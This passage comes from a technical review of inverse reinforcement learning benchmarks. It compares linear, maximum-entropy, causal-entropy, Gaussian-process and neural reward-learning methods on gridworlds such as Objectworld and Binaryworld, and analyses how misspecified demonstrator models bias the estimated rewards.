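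Parts of the map also depend on the random starting weights, which lie between 0 and 1. The demonstrator spends an average of only a quarter of a step per run in the upper-left corner, so the weight there can rise by at most about 0.5 over 200 gradient updates with a learning rate of 0.01. Its final value therefore still depends heavily on its starting value.

Even a perfect pair of maps would not be a controlled comparison. If the linear map looked better, the complete policy table, the larger discount factor or the better demonstrator could explain it. Lu's suggested settings also differ between the two methods. The linear example uses a discount factor of 0.5, while one of the MaxEnt examples uses 0.8 and 100 trajectories of 50 steps on a 10×10 grid.

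Alger also published the program for the course report's experiments. It compares MaxEnt IRL with a neural-network version, using a discount factor of 0.9 and scoring both by expected value difference. The program does not test linear IRL.

### Which model the MaxEnt script fits

Alger's MaxEnt program also differs from the 2008 model. It computes state values by ordinary value iteration, with a maximum over actions, and then turns the action values into probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues contrasted this model of single actions with their own. The 2008 method instead takes a soft maximum at every step of the backward pass.

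For the corridor with reward (0, 0, 1) and a discount factor of 0.9, the two calculations give these probabilities of going right.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum, then softmax | 69.2% | 84.7% | 71.1% |
| Soft maximum throughout | 67.1% | 85.1% | 73.7% |

The differences are small here, but they would bias the estimated reward even with unlimited data. They hardly matter in the 5×5 example script, because its discount factor of 0.01 makes future values almost irrelevant under either formula. They matter more at 0.9, the discount factor in Alger's experiments.

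The program then updates the weights with the usual rule, observed feature counts minus expected ones. For this model, the rule still moves the expected counts toward the observed ones, but it is not the gradient of the 2008 likelihood. The same file contains a soft version of the value calculation, which the program never calls. According to a comment there, the values seem to diverge, and the code rescales them on every pass to prevent this.

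A researcher who uses the script as "the MaxEnt baseline" is therefore testing a hybrid. Snoswell and colleagues found that even a faithful copy of the published algorithm does not compute the exact gradient, so poor results from such a baseline are weaker evidence about the 2008 model than the baseline's name would lead a reader to expect.

### Scoring several methods on the same data, 2012 and 2014

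Some early studies gave several methods the same demonstrations. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) compared three. Maximum-likelihood IRL chooses the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable under the model of single actions above. Policy matching minimises the squared difference between the learner's action probabilities and the demonstrator's. The multiplicative weights algorithm uses feature expectations. The comparison did not include MaxEnt IRL or linear IRL, but its results are relevant to both.

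The experiments used carefully designed grids because random rewards had made the test too easy. With random rewards, an algorithm can often do well just by finding the best cell. In the "narrow passage" grid, the agent had to reach a slightly better corner without stepping into a pit. The grid had 25 blocks of 2×2 cells, with one feature per block. The demonstrator collected a total reward of 0.996. Averaged over ten runs, maximum-likelihood IRL reached 0.987 and the other two methods stayed above 0.95. On a larger grid, where the agent had to follow rewarded paths to a goal, all three came close to the demonstrator's 0.936.

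The differences were much larger in a sailing problem, where the agent must reach a destination quickly while the wind direction changes at random. The reward has six features, and the true weight for sailing straight into the wind is −100,000. Each method received 5,120 trajectories.

| Method | Share of states with the demonstrator's action | Total true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 100% | −11.76 |
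| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 93.9% | −11.76 |
| Policy matching | 90.9% | −1,630 |
| Multiplicative weights | 83.9% | −15,440 |

Policy matching chose the demonstrator's action almost as often as maximum-likelihood IRL did, but its reward was more than a hundred times worse. Ratia and colleagues traced most of the loss to a few wrong actions that took the boat into the wind. Counting matching actions alone would not have revealed the difference in reward.

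Ratia and colleagues also tested the methods with gradients computed from a one-step approximation. Maximum-likelihood IRL did as well as before on the grids, but multiplicative weights no longer found a sensible policy. The researchers expected this, because errors in the feature expectations directly harm a method that matches them. MaxEnt IRL also matches feature expectations, so it has the same weakness.

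The closest thing to a side-by-side test of the two families is in Vroman's doctoral thesis, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014). Vroman ran seven methods on one 16×16 grid, including causal-entropy IRL and a linear-programming method called LPIRL. LPIRL works from trajectories and is a different method from Ng and Russell's programme. Vroman derived it from a later algorithm that tries to outperform the demonstrator.

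The grid had 16 blocks of 4×4 cells, with one feature per block, random weights and 30% wind. The demonstrator followed an optimal policy, and each trajectory had at most 60 steps. Vroman plotted the true reward earned by each method's policy against the number of trajectories, averaged over five repetitions. With enough trajectories, Vroman's own maximum-likelihood IRL and policy matching earned more than the other methods, including LPIRL and causal-entropy IRL.

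Causal-entropy IRL wrongly gave the highest weight to the block with the second-highest true weight. Its policy still earned a fairly high reward, because that block was also a good place to be. But it predicted the demonstrations badly, with a log probability of around −200, because its agent headed to a different place from the one in the demonstrations.

Causal-entropy IRL's poor result may be partly due to the test setup, which gave it only 100 iterations and every other method 1,000. Vroman chose the number of iterations that gave the best results, so longer runs may not have helped, but Vroman doesn't report whether the causal-entropy fit had converged. The scoring may also have favoured maximum-likelihood IRL. Where a method returned a reward, Vroman turned it into a policy with action probabilities proportional to $e^{0.75Q}$. Maximum-likelihood IRL had used the same factor of 0.75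 when fitting its reward, but causal-entropy IRL normally uses a factor of 1, so its agent would act more randomly in the test than in the fitted model.

The thesis also gives an example of what can be learned from one trajectory when there are few features. On a 5×5 grid with puddles, a demonstrator walks once from the start to the goal by a shortest route that avoids the puddles. The three features are ground, puddle and goal. Maximum-likelihood IRL gave the goal the highest reward and puddles a lower reward than ground, and under this reward the recorded path had a probability of 17%. If each of the 25 cells had its own reward, we could not tell from one trajectory whether a dry cell off the route was better or worse than a puddle.

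Both studies, and the versions of the competing methods they test, are more than a decade old. They are still useful for their designs, which most later example code does not match.

### Shortest paths on a 28×28 grid

In *Long-Term Motion Prediction in Traffic*, a master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, Hengel (2020) compared MaxEnt IRL with LEARCH, a method from 2009, and measured how the error falls as the number of demonstrations grows. For each demonstration, LEARCH plans the lowest-cost path under the current costs, then raises the costs along that path and lowers them along the demonstrated one until the two paths agree. It also requires the demonstrated path to beat the alternatives by a margin, as linear IRL tries to do, but it needs only trajectories.

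Each test grid had 28×28 cells. The cost of a cell was a weighted sum of 16 smooth bumps at random positions. The positions changed from grid to grid, but all grids shared the same weights, so a method could learn one set of weights from several grids. Each demonstration was the lowest-cost path between a random start and a random target. Hengel varied the number of demonstrations per grid from 1 to 100 and the number of training grids from 1 to 20, then tested the weights on new grids.

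The first main score was the average distance between the cells on the predicted path and those on the demonstrated path. The second was the average difference between the true and estimated cost maps after rescaling. The tests also included two simple baselines, one with all weights equal to 1 and one with random weights between 0 and 1.

LEARCH did best overall and needed the fewest demonstrations. Most of its improvement came within the first 15 demonstrations per grid. MaxEnt IRL needed the most data and gained more from additional grids than from additional demonstrations on the same grid. With only one training grid, it did worse than random weights. With more grids, it matched LEARCH on path distance, but its cost maps remained less accurate.

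Hengel attributes the poor result on one grid to the true and random weights both lying between 0 and 1, while MaxEnt IRL can return larger ones. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the lowest-cost paths unchanged, so size alone can't explain the result. The weights must also have been wrong relative to one another.

The set-up put MaxEnt IRL at a disadvantage in at least two ways. First, the demonstrators never made a mistake, and in a world without wind the likelihood then has no finite maximum. Second, the model pooled the demonstrations. It used all the starting cells to set the initial probabilities and treated every target as a possible ending, so it did not match each start to its own target. LEARCH, by contrast, planned each route between the correct pair of cells. Ziebart and colleagues had also taken each trip's destination into account in the taxi study.

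The thesis also prints the forward pass with the states mixed up, as in the 2008 text. If the program followed the printed formula, its expected visit counts were wrong. Hengel's finding that maximum entropy had the highest sample complexity therefore applies to this implementation on error-free shortest paths, and it would be risky to extend it to the method in general.

There was also little room for improvement. With all weights equal to 1, the predicted paths were already within 0.58 cells of the demonstrations on average, and nearly half of the path segments matched. Hengel therefore recommends repeating the comparison in a different environment.

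*Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) reports a more favourable result for MaxEnt IRL. It tested a new algorithm against MaxEnt IRL on a small grid, using 30 demonstrations from random starting cells. The new algorithm updates the policy and the reward together instead of solving the planning problem again for each reward. It converged much faster than MaxEnt IRL, but the two recovered the reward about equally well.

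### Linear programming with complete and incomplete data

When linear IRL receives the full policy, it can recover much of the reward. Zhu and colleagues gave their version the optimal action in all 256 cells of a 16×16 grid, with a penalty of 2. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a random reward scores about 0. An optimal policy for the estimated reward took the demonstrator's action in 94% of the cells. The linear programme requires the demonstrator's action to be optimal in every cell, so in the other 6% the two actions were presumably tied. The calculation took 1.65 seconds.

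Trajectories give linear IRL much less to work with. O’Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a trajectory version on 5×5 grids. The program repeatedly guesses a reward, simulates an agent that maximises it, and subtracts that agent's discounted visits from the demonstrator's. Let $m(s)$ be the running total of these differences for cell $s$. The next guess solves

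$$\max_R\ \sum_s m(s)R(s) - 1.2\sum_s|R(s)|\qquad\text{subject to}\quad |R(s)|\le 1.$$

The cells are independent in this problem, so each cell's reward can be set separately. The best value is 1 if $m(s)$ is above 1.2, −1 if it is below −1.2, and 0 in between. The program can never return 0.5, however many trajectories it receives. If a demonstrator values one cell half as much as another, the estimate will either give both cells the same reward or give at least one of them a reward of 0 or −1.

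The corridor solutions in the earlier section also consisted of −1, 0 and 1, but linear IRL can produce values in between, because the original programme for a known policy has constraints that link the cells.

O'Briant also shows that what can be learned from a demonstrator's apparent mistakes depends on their cause. In most of these gridworlds, the demonstrator always chooses the best action and the wind causes the errors. The wind blows equally often in every direction, however much reward is lost, so the errors carry no information about how strong the demonstrator's preferences are. In the corridor, the rewards (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1) therefore remain indistinguishable even with 30% wind.

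When the random bonuses of Rust's model replace wind, mistakes that lose little reward become more common than those that lose a lot, so their frequencies carry information about the reward. O'Briant found that this change allowed a modified form of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to identify the reward. It was slightly less accurate than Rust's estimator, but it ran up to 27 times faster and solved up to 20 times fewer planning problems.

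The source of randomness in the demonstrations affects how to interpret the gridworld tests. MaxEnt IRL assumes the kind of randomness a soft-optimal demonstrator produces, but in the 5×5 grid from 2000, which later tests often copy, the demonstrator is optimal and the randomness comes from wind.

### The econirl study

In the most recent comparison, causal-entropy IRL did badly even though the demonstrator fit its assumptions perfectly. econirl's *Gridworld navigation* (2026), part of the documentation of a Python package, tested twelve estimators on an 8×8 grid without wind. Agents could move in four directions or stay, and they remained at the goal once they arrived. In each of three replications, 500 simulated agents started in the same corner and made 20 choices each, which gave 10,000 observations.

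The agents were soft-optimal with a discount factor of 0.95. Their reward had three parts:

- a step term of −0.1 for each period away from the goal
- a bonus of 10 for a move that reaches the goal
- a distance term of −0.1 times the number of moves to the goal, divided by 16.

The score was the total variation distance between the true and estimated action probabilities. As usually defined, this is the amount of probability that the estimate assigns to the wrong actions, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. The table leaves out five of the estimators.

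| Estimator | Distance from the true choice probabilities | Runs that converged |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's nested fixed-point estimator | 0.0004 | 3 of 3 |
| Estimator based on observed choice frequencies | 0.0081 | 3 of 3 |
| f-IRL, with a separate reward for each cell and action | 0.0509 | 3 of 3 |
| Copying the recorded actions | 0.1298 | 3 of 3 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 0.2567 | 0 of 3 |
| Causal-entropy IRL | 0.3632 | 0 of 3 |
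| Causal-entropy IRL with a neural network | 0.3986 | 3 of 3 |

Causal-entropy IRL had about 900 times the error of Rust's estimator in recovering the true probabilities, and it took 251 seconds, compared with 12 for Rust's estimator. Even copying the recorded actions, without using a reward, was more accurate than causal-entropy IRL.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* proved that the two methods are equivalent for linear rewards like this one, so a gap this large between them is surprising.

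econirl offers an explanation based on identification. The step and distance terms depend only on the agent's current cell, so they are the same for all five actions. According to econirl, they therefore cancel out of every choice probability, and only the weight on the goal bonus can be identified. The gradient method can then drift along the other two directions, and in one replication the policy collapsed.

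The first part of this is true only of the immediate reward. The step term is the same for every action now, but an agent that stays put will incur it again, while one that reaches the goal will not. In a two-state example, an agent in a single cell can stay or leave for a goal that it never leaves again. The goal also has two actions, both of which keep the agent there, and there is no bonus. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no step cost, a soft-optimal agent leaves the cell half the time. With a step cost of 1 for each period in the cell, it leaves 80% of the time, even though both actions have the same immediate cost. The state-only reward in the corridor was identifiable for the same reason.

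We can use Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues to check which of econirl's three weights the choices identify. A change in reward leaves a soft-optimal policy the same only if it has the form $v(s)-\gamma v(s')$ for every possible move from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose we raise only the step weight, by 1. This condition then gives $v(s) = 1/(1-0.95) = 20$ for staying in an ordinary cell and $v = 0$ at the goal. The reward for moving into the goal would therefore have to change by 20, but it changes by only 1, so the policy must change.

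A similar calculation rules out changes to the distance weight. If the agent receives the bonus only once, on arrival, the only remaining combination that leaves behaviour unchanged is adding 1 to the step weight and 19 to the bonus, which is equivalent to giving the agent 1 in every period for ever. The choices therefore identify two of the three directions, not one. The distance weight may still be hard to estimate in practice, since moving one cell closer to the goal changes the distance term by only about 0.006.

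A more basic problem with the explanation is that lack of identification can account for a wrong reward but not a wrong policy. If two features canceled out of every choice probability, drift in their weights would not change those probabilities. The estimated weights would be meaningless, but the policy would still be right.

The collapsed replication does not account for the whole error either. An average error of 0.3632 over three replications means a total of about 1.09, and one replication can contribute at most 1. The other two therefore contributed at least about 0.09 between them, so at least one had an error of about 0.045 or more, over 100 times the average error of Rust's estimator.

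The most likely cause is the optimisation. None of the three causal-entropy runs met its own convergence test, although according to econirl a cautious test can fail even when the policy is accurate. Rust's estimator maximised the same kind of likelihood and nearly reproduced the true choice probabilities, so the data and the three features were good enough. The result suggests a problem with this implementation, or with plain gradient ascent when some directions have little curvature, and is weak evidence against the causal-entropy model itself.

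econirl did not report how close any of the estimated rewards came to the truth, on the grounds that the weights were not identified. Since two directions are identified, such a comparison would have been possible after fixing the constant. As it stands, the study measures predicted behaviour.

### What each method received and how it scored

The scores below use different grids and measures, so they can't be ranked against one another.

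| Study and method | Grid | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alger, linear IRL | 5×5 | action in all 25 cells | no score; the exact solution is zero everywhere |
| Alger, MaxEnt IRL with an ordinary maximum | 5×5 | 20 trajectories of 15 steps | no score |
| Zhu and colleagues, linear IRL | 16×16 | action in all 256 cells | cosine similarity 0.85; 94% of actions matched |
| O’Briant, linear IRL from trajectories | 5×5 | simulated trajectories | can return only −1, 0 or 1 |
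| Ratia and colleagues, maximum-likelihood IRL | 10×10 | demonstrations from an optimal policy | true reward 0.987, against the demonstrator's 0.996 |
| Vroman, causal-entropy IRL | 16×16 | trajectories of up to 60 steps | highest weight on the second-best block |
| Hengel, MaxEnt IRL | 28×28 | 1 to 100 cheapest paths per grid | worse than random weights with one training grid; close to LEARCH on path distance with more |
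| econirl, MaxEnt IRL | 8×8 | 500 trajectories of 20 steps | choice probabilities off by 0.2567 |
| econirl, causal-entropy IRL | 8×8 | 500 trajectories of 20 steps | choice probabilities off by 0.3632 |
| econirl, Rust's estimator | 8×8 | 500 trajectories of 20 steps | choice probabilities off by 0.0004 |

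## Gridworlds whose reward is not linear in the features

In most of the gridworld tests so far, a weighted sum of the chosen features could express the true reward exactly. Levine and colleagues built a gridworld called Objectworld, where the true reward is not linear in the features.

Objectworld is a grid, usually 32×32, with coloured objects on random cells. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The agent moves in one of four directions or stays where it is, with a 30% chance of moving in a random direction instead. A cell has a reward of +1 if it lies within three cells of outer colour 1 and within two cells of outer colour 2, −1 if it meets only the first condition, and 0 otherwise. The inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors. The features are the distances from the cell to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, so two colours give four features.

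Estimating a separate reward for each cell would avoid features, but those rewards would not apply in a new world where the objects have moved.

### Why a weighted sum fails

Three cells are enough to show the problem.

| Cell | Distance to colour 1 | Distance to colour 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If cells A, B and C have the same distances to the distractors, each of B's distances is halfway between those of A and C. Any weighted sum of distances therefore gives B the average of the rewards it gives A and C. If those two rewards are correct, B gets 0.5 instead of −1.

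This also undermines feature matching. An agent that spends half its time in A and half in C has the same average distances as one that always stays in B, but it earns 0.5 per step and the agent in B earns −1. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that matching the features also matches the true reward holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features.

Levine and colleagues also tried binary features, each of which indicates whether the distance to a colour is below some threshold. A weighted sum of these can fit A, B and C, because the reward can now rise and fall as each distance changes. But it cannot represent a reward that depends on a combination of colours. Moving close to colour 1 raises the reward from 0 to +1 if colour 2 is also near, and lowers it from 0 to −1 if colour 2 is far away. In a weighted sum, being near colour 1 has to add the same amount in both cases. If the four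 combinations of near and far were equally common, the best least-squares fit would give colour 1 no weight and predict 0.5 near colour 2 and −0.5 elsewhere. An agent with this reward might settle beside an object of colour 2 with no colour 1 nearby, where the true reward is zero.

### A Gaussian process instead of a weighted sum

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Gaussian-process IRL (GPIRL), the method that Levine and colleagues proposed, treats the reward as such a function of the features. For cells with features $x$ and $y$, the covariance of the rewards is

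$$k(x,y) = \beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_k \Lambda_k (x_k-y_k)^2\Big).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the overall size of the rewards, and $\Lambda_k$ sets how much feature $k$ matters. With $\Lambda_k = 1$, the rewards of two cells that differ by 1 in a single distance have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 if they differ by 3. The method learns a $\Lambda_k$ close to zero for a distractor, so the distractor has little effect on the estimated reward.

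GPIRL estimates the rewards at a set of reference points, mainly the features of the cells that the demonstrator visited, and interpolates between them. It chooses these rewards, $\beta$ and the $\Lambda_k$ to make the recorded actions probable while keeping the reward function simple. The paper calls its model of the demonstrator MaxEnt, but the equations are those of a soft-optimal policy, as in causal-entropy IRL. Because the reward function is more flexible than a linear one, the likelihood is no longer concave and the search needs several random restarts. The computing time also grows with the cube of the number of reference points.

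In the Objectworld tests, each method received between 4 and 128 trajectories of eight steps. Levine and colleagues compared GPIRL with linear MaxEnt IRL, with and without an L1 penalty, and with FIRL, their earlier method that builds new features by combining the given ones. They also ran five margin-based methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, which did consistently worse. They measured the expected value difference in the training world and in four new worlds with the objects in other places, and repeated each test eight times.

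With 16 or more trajectories, GPIRL's reward produced behaviour as good as the true reward did, and it also worked well in the new worlds. Linear MaxEnt IRL improved with more data but still did worse than GPIRL, even with the L1 penalty, which helped. The difference was larger with raw distances than with binary features. With 32 trajectories, GPIRL stayed accurate when the number of colours rose from 2 to 12.

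A second test used a simulated three-lane highway. The demonstrator drove as fast as possible but slowed down near police vehicles, so the value of speed depended on another feature. With binary features, GPIRL was only slightly better than the older methods on the highway where it had learned, but much better on new ones. Testing on new highways revealed that the older methods' rewards had worked on the first one without capturing how police affected the value of speed.

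Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these tests to be hard for methods that assume a linear reward. They expect MaxEnt IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when a weighted sum of known features is adequate.

### The same gradient, passed into a neural network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the maximum-entropy gradient and replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. If $g(f(s),\theta)$ is the reward that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to a cell with features $f(s)$, the gradient is

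$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta} = \sum_s\big(\mu_D(s)-\mathbb E[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial g(f(s),\theta)}{\partial\theta},$$

plus a term for a penalty on large weights. The bracket is the usual difference between observed and expected visits, here for a single cell. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, turns it into changes to the weights. For a weighted sum, the derivative of $g$ is just $f(s)$, which gives the original gradient. With hidden layers, as with GPIRL, the likelihood is no longer concave.

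The network in the main tests had two hidden layers. On Objectworld, it needed more demonstrations than GPIRL, which learned a good reward from only a few, but it eventually matched GPIRL in both the training world and new ones, with either kind of feature. Linear MaxEnt IRL could not capture the reward well. The network also overfitted slightly more as distractors were added.

Wulfmeier and colleagues then removed the ready-made distances and gave a five-layer network only the objects' positions, so it had to learn that distance matters. This network needed still more demonstrations but approached the performance of the version with ready-made features.

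They argue that the extra data a network needs will not matter for robots that collect data automatically, and that the network has an advantage there because the time it takes to compute a reward does not grow with the number of demonstrations. In a study of people or animals with a few dozen recordings, it may matter more that GPIRL needs less data.

### Binaryworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues also designed a harder test, Binaryworld, in which every cell is randomly red or blue. The nine features of a cell are the colours in the 3×3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

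A weighted sum can barely predict this reward. Changing a red cell to blue raises the reward if it brings the number of blue cells from three to four, but lowers it if it brings the number from four to five. If the rewards are +1 and −1 and both colours are equally likely, the best weighted sum explains about 5.5% of the variation in reward.

GPIRL also has trouble, because similar features no longer mean similar rewards. A block with four blue cells and one with five can differ in a single cell, yet their rewards are opposite. Two blocks with four blue cells each can differ in eight cells and have the same reward. GPIRL gave inaccurate rewards to those of the 512 possible blocks that it had not encountered. With 128 demonstrations, the network reconstructed the reward map accurately. GPIRL needed more demonstrations than the network to do well, whereas on Objectworld the network needed more.

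The amount of data each method needs therefore depends on whether its assumptions suit the reward. GPIRL assumes that the reward varies smoothly, which helps when similar distances have similar rewards and hurts when the reward depends on an exact count.

### Objectworld in 2026

Researchers still use Objectworld, but no longer always with a non-linear reward. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a 10×10 version with several demonstrators. Each demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of binary colour features, so a good score there is not evidence that a method can recover non-linear rewards. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had earlier kept the non-linear rules and added demonstrators with up to six different rewards. Some current work on neural rewards uses other tests, such as the mazes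 and simulated robot tasks in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, does use the original non-linear reward, on a 32×32 grid with 50 objects. It keeps the maximum-entropy likelihood but makes a cell's reward depend on how far its features $\phi$ are from a learned point $\theta$:

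$$R(s) = -\tfrac12 d(\phi(s),\theta)^2.$$

One version uses ordinary Euclidean distance. The other uses distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with radius. With a curvature of −1, the distance is

$$d = \operatorname{arcosh}\Big(\sqrt{1+\|\phi\|^2}\sqrt{1+\|\theta\|^2}-\phi\cdot\theta\Big).$$

In 16 repeats, the hyperbolic models had a lower expected value difference than linear MaxEnt IRL, the neural network and the Euclidean version. They also outperformed these methods in four new worlds and as the number of objects rose from 8 to 50. The comparison did not include GPIRL, the strongest method in the original Objectworld tests.

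The four combinations of near and far suggest that curvature helps because hyperbolic distance can express a combination of colours better than a weighted sum can. Squared Euclidean distance cannot, because it is a sum of one term per feature. With 1 as near, 5 as far and $\theta = (0.75, 0)$, the reward is −0.39 near both colours, −1.39 near colour 2 only, −2.71 near neither and −2.96 near colour 1 only. This is the right order, except that the middle two rewards should be equal.

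But even the hyperbolic reward cannot reproduce Objectworld. The points within a given hyperbolic distance of $\theta$ form a convex set, so cell B, halfway between A and C, cannot be further from $\theta$ than both of them. The model therefore cannot give B the lowest reward of the three, although B's true reward is the lowest. The model's good scores show that its approximation leads to better behaviour than a weighted sum does, but not that it recovers the true reward. The published fits also use an approximate gradient, which makes them hard to interpret as maximum-likelihood estimates.

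### The form of the reward or the model of choice

A method can score badly on Objectworld because the features cannot express the reward, or because the demonstrator does not behave as the maximum-entropy model assumes. The demonstrator's behavior differs between experiments. In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020), for example, the demonstrator followed the model of single actions described earlier.

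| Experiment | Demonstrator | Linear MaxEnt IRL | More flexible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | soft-optimal, as the model assumes | behind GPIRL | GPIRL as good as the true reward from 16 trajectories |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | optimal, with 30% random actions | poor | GPIRL and the network both good |
| Kalweit and colleagues | single-action model | expected value difference 11.58 | 0.09 for a method with the right model of choice |

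The 2011 experiment is the best evidence that the linear reward itself hurts performance, because the model of how the demonstrator chooses actions was correct. With few trajectories, some of the gap may still be estimation error. The binary features need 128 weights, and four trajectories of eight steps contain only 32 actions. The improvement from the L1 penalty also suggests overfitting. More data should reduce this error, but a weighted sum of the features still could not represent a reward that depends on a combination of colours.

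In the 2015 experiment, all three methods used a wrong model of how actions were chosen, since the random actions were equally common however much reward they lost. GPIRL and the network still did well, so this error cannot have been the main reason the linear method failed.

Kalweit and colleagues almost eliminated sampling error by using 1.7 million recorded moves whose action frequencies matched the demonstrator's true probabilities. Their own method scored 0.09 and linear MaxEnt IRL scored 11.58, where lower is better. Their method estimated a separate reward for every cell and action and also assumed the right model of choice, so the comparison cannot show how much each advantage contributed. They also ran a version of MaxEnt IRL that does only one step of planning per update, and it scored 4.33. Both versions use a linear reward, so the features alone cannot explain a score as bad as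 11.58.

One can also change the model of choice and keep the reward linear, as Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022) did in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They let the amount of randomness vary from state to state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\mu(s)},$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the weight on entropy in state $s$, which the algorithm learns from the features together with the reward. On Objectworld with the 2011 settings, this improved both linear MaxEnt IRL and GPIRL clearly with up to 16 trajectories and slightly with more. With binary features and fewer than 32 trajectories, the weighted linear method even beat both GPIRL versions. With raw distances and more than eight trajectories, the Gaussian-process methods were much better than the linear ones, whichever model of choice they used.

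If the demonstrations came from the same soft-optimal policy as in 2011, the correct $\mu(s)$ is the same in every state, so the gain from learning it is surprising. Learning $\mu(s)$ may compensate for errors in the reward, for example by making the model's choices more random where the linear reward is misleading. If so, a better score is not evidence that the demonstrator's randomness varied between states.

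A cleaner test would run MaxEnt IRL on Objectworld with one feature per cell and plenty of data, and score it only on the training world. A weighted sum of those features can express the reward exactly, so any remaining loss would have to come from the model of the demonstrator's choices or from the optimisation.

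## Demonstrators who do not behave as the model assumes

MaxEnt IRL allows for imperfect behaviour only in the form of random mistakes, which become rarer as the loss of reward grows. Real demonstrators can also make systematic errors. They may discount the future more steeply than the observer assumes, hold false beliefs about where actions lead, or plan in a biased way. Collecting more trajectories reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct an error that all the trajectories share.

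### A short-sighted demonstrator

Suppose the corridor's true reward is (7, 0, 10) and the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a discount factor of 0.4. In cell 1 it stays 88% of the time, because the reward in cell 3 is two steps away and is heavily discounted. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9.

When the reward depends only on the state, a soft-optimal agent's choices depend on the discount factor $\gamma$ and the soft values $V$ only through their product. An observer who assumes $\hat\gamma$ can therefore reproduce the choices exactly with values of $\gamma V/\hat\gamma$. Putting these into the soft Bellman equation gives the estimated reward, up to a constant:

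$$\hat R(s) = R(s) - \left(1-\frac{\gamma}{\hat\gamma}\right)V(s).$$

The soft values in the corridor are 11.9, 6.8 and 16.7, and the factor in brackets is 0.56. After a shift that sets cell 2 to zero, the estimate is (4.2, 0, 4.5). Cell 1 appears to be worth 93% as much as cell 3, but the true figure is 70%. An agent that maximises this estimate with a discount factor of 0.9 stays in cell 1 for ever and collects 70 in true reward, when it could have collected 88 by walking to cell 3. The fitted model predicts the demonstrator's choices perfectly, so the observer cannot detect the error from the fit.

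Linear IRL produces the same error. A strictly optimal agent with this reward and a discount factor of 0.4 goes left in cell 1 and right elsewhere. With an assumed factor of 0.9, the linear programme's constraints allow only rewards that satisfy $R_1 \ge 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$, which excludes the true reward.

### When a wrong model does no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which wrong assumptions are harmless. They treat a behavioural model as a function that turns each reward into a policy. The demonstrator follows $g$, but the observer assumes $f$. With unlimited data, the algorithm returns a reward $\hat R$ for which $f(\hat R) = g(R)$, where $R$ is the true reward. The assumed model is robust if $\hat R$ is always equivalent to $R$. Equivalence can mean that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or, less strictly,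 that they have the same optimal policies.

A wrong model is harmless exactly when the demonstrator always acts as the model would predict for some equivalent reward. For example, doubling the weight on entropy changes a soft-optimal agent's choices in the same way as halving all its rewards, and halving them changes no ranking. This result requires the assumed model to yield an equivalent reward when it is correct, and to be able to produce every policy that the demonstrator might follow.

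| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal (linear IRL) | none | none |
| Single actions, $P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$ | a wrong $\beta$ | any demonstrator that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Causal entropy | a wrong weight on entropy | a wrong weight, and others with no simple description |

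The single-action model tolerates the widest range of demonstrators, but that range excludes soft-optimal ones, who may choose a worse action most often if it leaves more good options open. Confusing the two models can reverse the inferred preference. In the road map with three routes, a driver who followed the single-action model took route 3 on 43% of trips and each of the others on 29%, although route 3's reward was 0.3 lower. An observer who fits the causal-entropy model to those trips concludes that route 3's reward is 0.39 higher.

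### Small errors in the discount factor or the transitions

Two rewards with almost the same optimal policies would fail these tests, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between rewards instead of testing whether they are equivalent. It removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies, scales each reward to length 1, and takes half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

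Their Theorem 4 concerns an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor. It applies when actions can affect the next state, potential shaping leaves the model's policies unchanged, and the reward can be any function of the state, action and next state. Any error in the discount factor, however small, then rules out a guarantee that the distance stays below 0.5.

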